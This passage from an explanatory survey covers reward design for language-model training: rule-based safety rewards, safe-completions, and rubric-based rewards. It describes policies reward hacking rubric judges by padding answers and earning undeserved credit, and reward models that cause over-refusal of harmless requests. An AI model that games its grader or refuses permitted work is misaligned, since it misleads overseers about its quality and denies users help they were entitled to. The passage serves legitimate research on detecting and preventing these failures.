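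This hinge loss is zero once the better answer's total is at least 1 higher. Because the total includes the helpfulness score, the fitted weights have to be large enough to outweigh it. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2 to the car-theft instructions and −1 to a polite refusal. For the loss to be zero, the rules must add at least 4 more to the refusal's score than to the instructions' score. Weights of +2 for the ideal class and −2 for disallowed content would do this, giving totals of 1 for the refusal and 0 for the instructions.

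The rules can overrule the learned score only up to a point, because probabilities can't exceed 1 and the learned score has no fixed ceiling. If a more elaborate set of instructions scored 6 for helpfulness, its total with the same weights would be 4, enough to beat the refusal. Mu and colleagues checked for such failures on held-out examples before training any policy. With their largest grader, a flawed answer outranked the ideal one in 0.28 per cent of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.52 per cent for requests that deserved an answer. However, those examples came from the same process as the fitting data, and a policy under training will search for answers that nobody generated in advance.

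They also tried setting the weights by hand, with +1 for ideal answers, −1 for disallowed content and evenly spaced values in between. This generally produced more unnecessary refusals than the fitted weights. Multiplying the weights by 10 made the policy about as safe as one trained on human safety labels.

### Testing for over-refusal

A safety reward that works too well produces over-refusal, where the chatbot turns down harmless requests. One of the test models refused to discuss the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Mu and colleagues compared three policies, all trained on the same helpfulness data. One had nothing further, one added human safety labels, and one added the rule-based reward. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers in four tests:

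| Training | Avoids disallowed content, human judges | Answers safe requests, human judges | Avoids disallowed content, WildChat | Answers safe requests, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 98.8 | 95.5 |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3 | 97.0 | 95.2 | 99.5 |

Mu and colleagues took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers. They also used XSTest, which consists of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, and judged those answers with GPT-4.

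The rule-based reward removed most of the unnecessary refusals that came with human labels, but it also made the policy less safe. On WildChat, 4.8 per cent of the rule-based policy's answers contained disallowed content, against 1.2 per cent for the policy with human labels. Mu and colleagues summarise the human evaluation with an F1 score, a kind of average of safety and willingness to answer, on which the rule-based policy leads by 97.1 to 91.7. That average gives both qualities equal importance, which may suit a homework helper but not a chatbot that receives questions about weapons. The human judges were researchers on the team, although they didn't know which model had written which answer.

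The comparison with human labels depends heavily on how Mu and colleagues collected them. The first policy they trained with these labels refused every safe request in the test set. Annotators had included a refusal as a bad answer for only a third of the safe prompts, so refusals won far more often than they lost in the reward model's training data. Safety data made up only 1 per cent of that data. Mu and colleagues then added refusals as losing answers and trained the model again. The figures in the table are for this corrected version, though better data might have closed more of the gap.

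The added term can also correct a reward model that is already too cautious. In tests with a smaller policy, Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model that had learned from human safety labels, and unnecessary refusals fell by 16 percentage points. But policies trained with small, less accurate graders refused more often. The smallest grader judged 44 per cent of propositions correctly, compared with 94 per cent for the largest.

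### Safe-completions: multiplying the scores

Rule-Based Rewards first classify the request and then determine what a good response would be. This is fragile when the user's purpose is unclear. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that request the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which opened by asking how to light the charge.

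OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, so that the reward depends on what the answer contains. One model scores safety from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

An answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, no matter how helpful it is. If the two scores were simply added, better instructions for a crime would still get a higher reward than worse ones.

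Helpfulness can be direct, where the model does what the user asked, or indirect, where it serves the user's wider interests, for example by clearly explaining why it won't answer or by offering a useful safe alternative. Yuan and colleagues merge the two into a single score, which is high if the answer does well on either. When full compliance would get a low safety score, the policy can still earn a high reward by offering good alternatives.

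The merged score could reward an unnecessary redirection as much as a direct answer. Suppose a user asks how to replace the battery in a car key, a good direct answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and a courteous redirection to the dealer scores 0.9 as indirect help. Both are perfectly safe, so both get a reward of 0.9 and training wouldn't favour the direct answer. In practice, the scoring model may well give the redirection a lower score. Helpfulness on harmless prompts rose slightly in OpenAI's tests, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to avoid answering harmless questions.

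OpenAI changed the training examples and the content policy as well as the formula. Before reinforcement learning, the model now learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. Earlier examples had taught it only to comply or refuse. The test in the content policy is now whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. A broad overview of car thieves' methods is acceptable, but a user who announces a plan to hurt somebody gets a refusal even if the information requested is general.

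### What changed against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model resembling o4-mini, one to refuse and one with the new method, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those two differ in many other ways. Outside reviewers then judged pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's content policy:

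| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, matched model | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions, matched model | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. These are the most convincing results in the paper, because the reviewers applied their own standards.

The automated results are harder to interpret. On prompts with clear malicious intent, the matched model's helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. But on that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a response that offers safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. A model that adds alternatives to its refusals therefore gains a point or two by definition, whether or not the person asking wanted them.

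The new method also seems to make failures less serious. In a test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking. The matched models differed in the same direction, so the gap isn't only due to GPT-5 being a better model. But on malicious prompts about illicit activity, the matched safe-completions model gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the one trained to refuse. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

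All of these figures come from OpenAI, and none of them isolates the effect of multiplying the two scores. The reward and the training examples changed together, and Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version that added the scores or required a minimum safety score. A sum with well-chosen weights might have produced many of the same gains.

The stated aim is to maximise helpfulness while "strictly adhering" to safety constraints, but multiplying the two scores is strict only if the safety score must be 0 or 1. An answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety earns 0.60, while a perfectly safe answer that scores 0.55 for helpfulness earns 0.55, so the policy would learn to prefer the borderline violation. Higher helpfulness can still make up for lower safety when the scores are middling, and this becomes impossible only as safety approaches zero. A stricter designer could square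 the safety score, which would reduce the first answer's reward to 0.36 and leave the second's unchanged.

The two OpenAI systems also define a good refusal differently. Under the rules of Mu and colleagues, a hard refusal could contain only a brief apology and a statement of inability, so a refusal that also suggested something useful scored lower. Safe-completions training rewards such suggestions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a middle course by steering refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses.

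## Written criteria as the reward: Rubrics as Rewards and its failures

OpenAI's safe-completions training scores every answer by the same two standards. A developer can instead reward the policy for meeting a list of criteria specific to each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* on medical and science questions, where a good answer usually has to do several things.

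### From criteria to a reward

A language model writes the rubric from a prompt and a reference answer, which comes from an expert or a stronger model. The rubric typically has seven or eight criteria. The model labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and in training the labels carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A Pitfall criterion describes a common mistake, and an answer earns that criterion's weight by avoiding the mistake.

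The policy then writes 16 answers to the prompt, and a judge (here GPT-4o-mini) decides which criteria each answer meets. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the 16 rewards and makes the answers that beat their average more likely.

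A rubric for the woman whose father has chest pain might have five criteria. The table applies it to the short and long answers from the earlier example, and to a version of the long answer with one more sentence, which says that this may be a heart attack:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer | Long answer, one sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | Yes | No | No |
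| Says that this may be a heart attack | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains other possible causes | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids suggesting that she wait for the pain to pass | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

The rubric separates two answers that previously both scored 0.7, and a developer can see why they differ. But the added sentence raises the long answer's score to match the short one's, even though the long answer still doesn't tell her to call an ambulance. Calling a criterion "essential" only gives it a larger weight, and here the points for the symptoms and the other causes together make up for the missing advice.

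Gunjal and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose weights for the criteria, and the judge can give a low score to any answer that leaves out something vital. But there is no way to tell how much each criterion counted.

### Gains over a mark without a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. For comparison, they also trained it on scores that the same judge gave without a rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice questions.

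The version with one overall mark did best, scoring up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond than the policy trained without a rubric. These are relative gains, so a score of 20 would rise to about 26. The weighted sum also improved on the untrained model. Applying the same four general criteria, such as being concise, to every prompt worked less well because those criteria did not cover what each question needed.

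A smaller experiment, with training prompts from HealthBench itself, helps to explain the gain. All these policies learned from a single mark out of 10, but the judge had different information:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9 |
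| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Either a reference answer or a rubric on its own therefore added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. The exact weights seemed to matter little. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

In the main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well in both. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller, though it is also a different kind of task.

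### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, a Scale AI team that included Gunjal investigated this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026). They trained four policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on medical prompts and two on science prompts. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for one policy and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, for the other, and kept the other training settings the same.

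A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policies' answers but took no part in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority verdict on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria and 75.8 per cent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1 per cent in both fields. Since the panel used the same rubrics and weights as the training judge, any gap between their scores came from different verdicts on individual criteria.

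Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the policy's apparent progress came from mistaken verdicts. They saved a checkpoint of the policy every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{k \in B} w_k}{\sum_{k \in A} w_k}$$

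Here $A$ is the set of criteria, across all the test prompts, that the judge has newly credited at a checkpoint, $B$ is the subset of $A$ that the whole panel rejects, and $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$. If the judge newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject 8 of them, the exploitation rate is 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

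| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, behaved the same way. With the weak medical judge, the rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence of hacking than its level. Suppose a policy's answers fail 1,000 criteria, and the judge wrongly credits a random 10 per cent of them each time it grades. About 90 of the roughly 100 wrong credits at each checkpoint will be new, even if the policy learns nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude from the strong judge's results that better judging reduces exploitation without eliminating it, but ordinary grading errors could also explain that judge's steady rate of 15 to 28 per cent.

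In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, so the policy did improve at first. By step 450 the panel's score had slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score had kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, fell similarly, from a peak of 29.3 per cent at step 200 to 27.7 per cent at step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 per cent on HealthBench at step 350 and was still at 31.6 per cent at step 450.

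Few developers can afford to have three frontier models grade every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This difference, the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

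In the same test, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its prompt included the rubric, about twice the highest score the weak judge's policy reached without it. The model could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but it couldn't predict the criteria without seeing them.

### How judges give undeserved credit

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 criteria that the training judge had credited and the whole panel had rejected. They used language models to describe each mistake and sort the descriptions into categories.

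In 36.0 per cent of cases, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. For example, if a criterion says that the answer should tell the woman to call an ambulance and keep her father resting, the judge may accept an answer that mentions only the ambulance.

In another 34.6 per cent, the judge counted something as stated when the answer only implied it. For example, it might credit "tells her to call an ambulance" when the answer only says that doctors treat such pain as an emergency.

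The remaining 29.4 per cent were imprecise matches, where the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but didn't make the required claim. For example, an answer that mentions only angina might get credit for saying that this may be a heart attack.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already told the judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so repeating that instruction probably wouldn't help. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent the first kind of mistake, but the other two can occur even when a criterion makes a single claim.

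### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward bad answers if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the untrained policy's answers on 500 prompts. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4 per cent.

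The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that it is easy to list what an answer should contain but impossible to list every way it might go wrong. In these rubrics, criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of the first group that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its score on the second fell slightly,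 from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the presence criteria also tended to be longer and to contain more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and they didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the problem went away. The way the verdicts are added up may also contribute to the problem, which the ProRubric experiments examine.

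How far the policy departed from the original objective depends on what that objective was. If the goal was to meet the rubric, the policy got closer to it, since the panel also found that it met more criteria. If the goal was to answer as a careful doctor would, the ratings suggest that training made the policy worse, though the panel is only a proxy for such a doctor.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the experts about as closely, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

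That check supports the finding about exploitation, because the experts also judged whether answers met written criteria. It offers much less support for the preference for the untrained policy, because the experts didn't compare the two policies' answers, so no human confirmed that the trained policy's answers were worse overall.

The judges without rubrics also had instructions on what to look for, and these penalized long answers. The judges were told to give 5 for factual correctness to an answer with one or two false claims and 3 to an answer with three or four. If 5 per cent of a policy's claims are false, an answer with 20 claims will have one false claim on average and score 5, while an answer with 60 claims will have three and score 3. In the study's data, meeting more presence criteria was associated with more false claims but not with a larger share of false claims. The drop of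 0.85 in factual correctness may therefore come mostly from length.

The loss of conciseness is harder to dismiss, because all three judges reported it independently and the answers had become almost three times as long. The extra length would matter to a woman trying to find out whether to call an ambulance.

The declines were smaller on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training and give 22.5 per cent of their weight to checking for errors and unwanted content. On these prompts, conciseness fell by 1.38 points, factual correctness by 0.42 and overall quality by only 0.24, while completeness rose by 0.84. Among the prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, the judges without rubrics preferred the trained policy 43 per cent of the time. Training therefore seems to have made the answers worse overall, but how much worse depends heavily on the prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues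 trained each policy only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between runs.

### Telling very good answers apart

One way to improve a rubric is to make it better at ranking good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that mistakes in scoring the best answers do the most damage, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest.

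They rank the untrained policy's answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Let $q(u)$ be the true rank of the answer that the reward places at rank $u$. After training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the average true rank of the policy's answers is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ gives answers near the top far more influence. With $\beta = 0.1$, a perfect reward produces an average rank of 0.90. The average stays at 0.90 if the reward reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, but falls to 0.60 if it reverses the best half.

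In this method, GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the prompt alone. It then compares two strong answers from other models and adds or refines criteria to capture the differences between them. After each revision, the new rubric ranks the available answers again, and the top two become the next pair. In one medical example, two good answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging, such as a CT scan, which only one met.

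Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model:

| Rubric | Health, win rate | Finance, win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
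| Refined with four pairs of very good answers | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs, from a wider range of models | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. With the most refined rubrics, the decline came much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners, so the win rates measure how well the rubrics capture GPT-4.1's preferences. Using one model for both was deliberate, to keep differences in preferences between two judges from affecting the result. The HealthBench scores are a better check because physicians wrote those rubrics.

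The theory also explains only part of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of high-quality answers, counting ties as mistakes. Agreement rose from 40.3 per cent for the first rubrics to 49.2 per cent after refinement with four pairs. Drawing the four pairs from a wider range of models produced slightly lower agreement, 47.9 per cent, but the best policies.

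Comparing excellent answers may also do little to prevent padding and false claims. Excellent answers rarely contain the mistakes that a policy might learn, so comparing two of them won't show that a penalty is needed. In the health rubrics, only 6.6 per cent of the refinements added penalties or prohibitions, and comparisons between good answers produced more of these than comparisons between very good ones.

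### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy can most easily exploit a criterion that is rewarded at every training step. Many rubrics include a requirement such as "well organised", and a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted list may satisfy the judge each time, whatever the list contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, Scale AI, August 2026) therefore omits a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt with the same shortened rubric, so their rewards remain comparable.

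On average over many steps, this gives each answer the same advantage over the others as the full rubric would, apart from a change of scale that GRPO removes. But an answer's lead can vary from step to step. If half the criteria are missing at each step, an answer that beats the others because of one criterion has that lead only half the time, while an answer that is better in many small ways will usually stay ahead. Yang and colleagues offer this as an unproven intuition for why the method might work.

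They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers every 20 steps. The test prompts came from the hard part of HealthBench and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. With the full rubric, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at around step 240 in the stronger judge's view, then got worse while GPT-4o-mini's score continued to rise. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

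| Criteria omitted | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline. The science policy still lost most of what early stopping would have kept, since even the ordinary run peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with half the criteria omitted. Dropout is useful if a developer doesn't know when to stop, but checking the policy at regular intervals with a stronger judge, or perhaps with the self-internalization gap, would have been more valuable here. Omitting about 60 per cent of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than using them all, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

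Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout, the random omission of criteria. If three near-duplicate criteria each have a 50 per cent chance of omission, all three will be omitted only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore group similarly worded criteria and omit each group as a whole, so the requirement disappears half the time. They call this Block Dropout and report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout.

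Most of these results come from a single training run each, and the one setting that was run twice gave very different scores. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with ordinary dropout at the 50 per cent rate. One run averaged 26.2, 3.0 points above training with the full rubric and the largest medical gain in the paper. The other averaged 23.1, about the same as the full rubric's 23.2. Block Dropout's 2.8-point advantage comes from a comparison with this weaker run. In the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored higher than Block Dropout, by 26.2 to 25.1. The improvement on science questions at 8 billion parameters is larger than this variation, but the smaller medical gains could easily be chance.

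Even if dropout works as intended, it can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. It may make it harder for a policy that pads its answers to gain reward from any one requirement, but the padding itself won't lower the reward unless the rubric penalizes it.

### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for missing criteria before a policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that repeatedly attacks and repairs each rubric before training begins.

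A language model acts as the attacker and writes an answer that should meet every criterion but is still bad. One such answer names Paris as the capital of France, then says it is in Asia. If the rubric only checks the name of the capital, this answer gets full marks. Another judge confirms that the defect is real and serious, and a repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change.

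Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the repaired rubrics could pick the better of two answers, on nine sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and safety. RubricArmor averaged 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 for their version of the *Chasing the Tail* method and 70.1 for rubrics written directly from the prompt. When the attacker described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, the average was only 71.7 per cent, so the concrete examples appear to be important. On one benchmark, the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, which suggests that most repairs made existing criteria more precise.

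They then trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real user prompts. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a slightly higher ordinary win rate, 40.0 per cent against 39.6, but RubricArmor had the higher length-corrected win rate, 33.6 per cent against 31.9. Because padding is a common way to exploit a rubric, Yang, Zhang and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence that their method reduces reward hacking.

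The evidence is rather thin because they didn't track how a stronger judge's scores changed during training or measure an exploitation rate. A policy trained on the repaired rubrics might still have peaked and declined. The method also depends on the attacker finding the same tricks the policy will later find. A new criterion requiring Paris to be in Europe would catch the answer that puts it in Asia, but not one that puts it on the Danube. A more general criterion against false statements would cover both, if the judge has enough geographic knowledge to apply it.

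## How criteria are added up: the ProRubric experiments

Rubric Dropout and RubricArmor change which criteria count, but the reward remains a weighted sum. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether the sum itself causes some of the harm. It keeps the criteria the same, changes the rule for combining the verdicts, and measures the effect on a chatbot's medical advice. It also proposes a replacement, ProRubric, which gives credit for whole groups of criteria instead of single ones.

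### Easy points and hard points

A weighted sum allows compensation, where success on some criteria makes up for failure on another, as it did for the long chest-pain answer.

The paper's example compares a correct triage decision (a judgement of how urgently someone needs care) with a reminder to drink water. If the two criteria have equal weights, they earn the same reward. Suppose a policy meets each of them in 40 per cent of its answers. Raising either rate to 90 per cent would add the same amount to the average reward, but triage takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, while almost any model can add a sentence about water. Training will therefore tend to improve performance on the easier criterion first.

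By itself, this explains only why triage might fail to improve. The sum still rewards good triage, so it doesn't train the policy to get worse at it. The advice will get worse only if the material that earns the easy points also does harm, for example by making the one sentence the reader needs hard to find.

### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with rubrics. Each medical rubric has around 30 criteria. They then tested the model on HealthBench using two scores. Rubric coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, such as whether it clearly states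 an emergency referral.

Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Published work usually reports only coverage, the measure that improved here. Appropriateness also fell for a model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

After training, the policy's answers were about four times as long. In one test case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One of them was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. In another answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

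How far appropriateness fell depends heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Untrained | Trained on the sum | Trained with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (main judge) | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite passed the untrained policy's answers while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them. After the policy was trained on the sum, this share rose to nearly half. The policy may therefore have learned to exploit that model family's mistakes, as well as gaps in the rubric. But all three judges ranked the policies in the same order. Two of them also compared medical answers without seeing any rubric. Among comparisons with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66 per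 cent and the other in 94 per cent.

### Length, weights, the KL penalty and the data

The researchers then changed other parts of the training while still adding the criteria up:

| Training with a weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 27.9 | 27.7 |
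| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 49.3 | 28.4 |

Halving the maximum length made answers 42 per cent shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. This is good evidence that length isn't the whole problem, but it could still be part of it, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The reweighted rubric also gave no credit for formatting or duplicate criteria and subtracted points for needless tests. It still didn't help, so choosing better weights for the sum may not be enough.

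The stronger KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but only by preventing most of the learning, so coverage ended less than 2 points above the untrained model's.

To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the rubrics did no harm when used only to choose examples. Imitation also matched ProRubric's coverage and beat its appropriateness by almost 30 points, but it lowered performance elsewhere. At 8 billion parameters, for instance, the imitating model scored 12 points below the untrained one on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where ProRubric gained 7.

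### Credit for a whole group

ProRubric divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $W_k$ be the total weight of the criteria in group $k$. The reward is

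$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product works like the one in safe-completions training, where a single zero removes all the credit.

The chest-pain rubric could have one group for urgent action (call an ambulance, say that this may be a heart attack, don't suggest waiting) and another for explanation (other symptoms, other causes). Their weights are 2.9 and 1.0. The short answer completes the first group and keeps its reward of 0.74. The long answer with one added sentence also scored 0.74 when the criteria were summed, but it now fails the first group and gets 1.0/3.9, or 0.26.

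Grouping also changes which improvements pay. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets them independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Under a sum, the expected score is the average of the three, so raising any one probability pays at a rate of one third. Under the grouped rule, the expected score is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.162$, and the rate for each criterion is the product of the other two probabilities:

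$$\text{hard criterion: } 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81, \qquad \text{easy criterion: } 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$$

A rise of 10 percentage points on the hard criterion therefore adds 0.081, while the same rise on an easy one adds 0.018. With the sum, either rise would add 0.033.

This works less well when a group contains several hard criteria. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the reward for improving either hard criterion is only 0.18, which is less than it would be with a sum.

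The reward also becomes sparser. GRPO, which here compares eight answers at a time, learns nothing if they all get the same reward. If the policy meets the hard criterion only 2 per cent of the time and the rubric has only this group, all eight answers will get the same reward about 88 per cent of the time. Under the sum, this would happen 16 per cent of the time, though most of the differences in reward would come from the easy criteria. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single group, about two thirds of the sets of eight answers had identical rewards, and coverage fell from ProRubric's 35.0 to 33.5.

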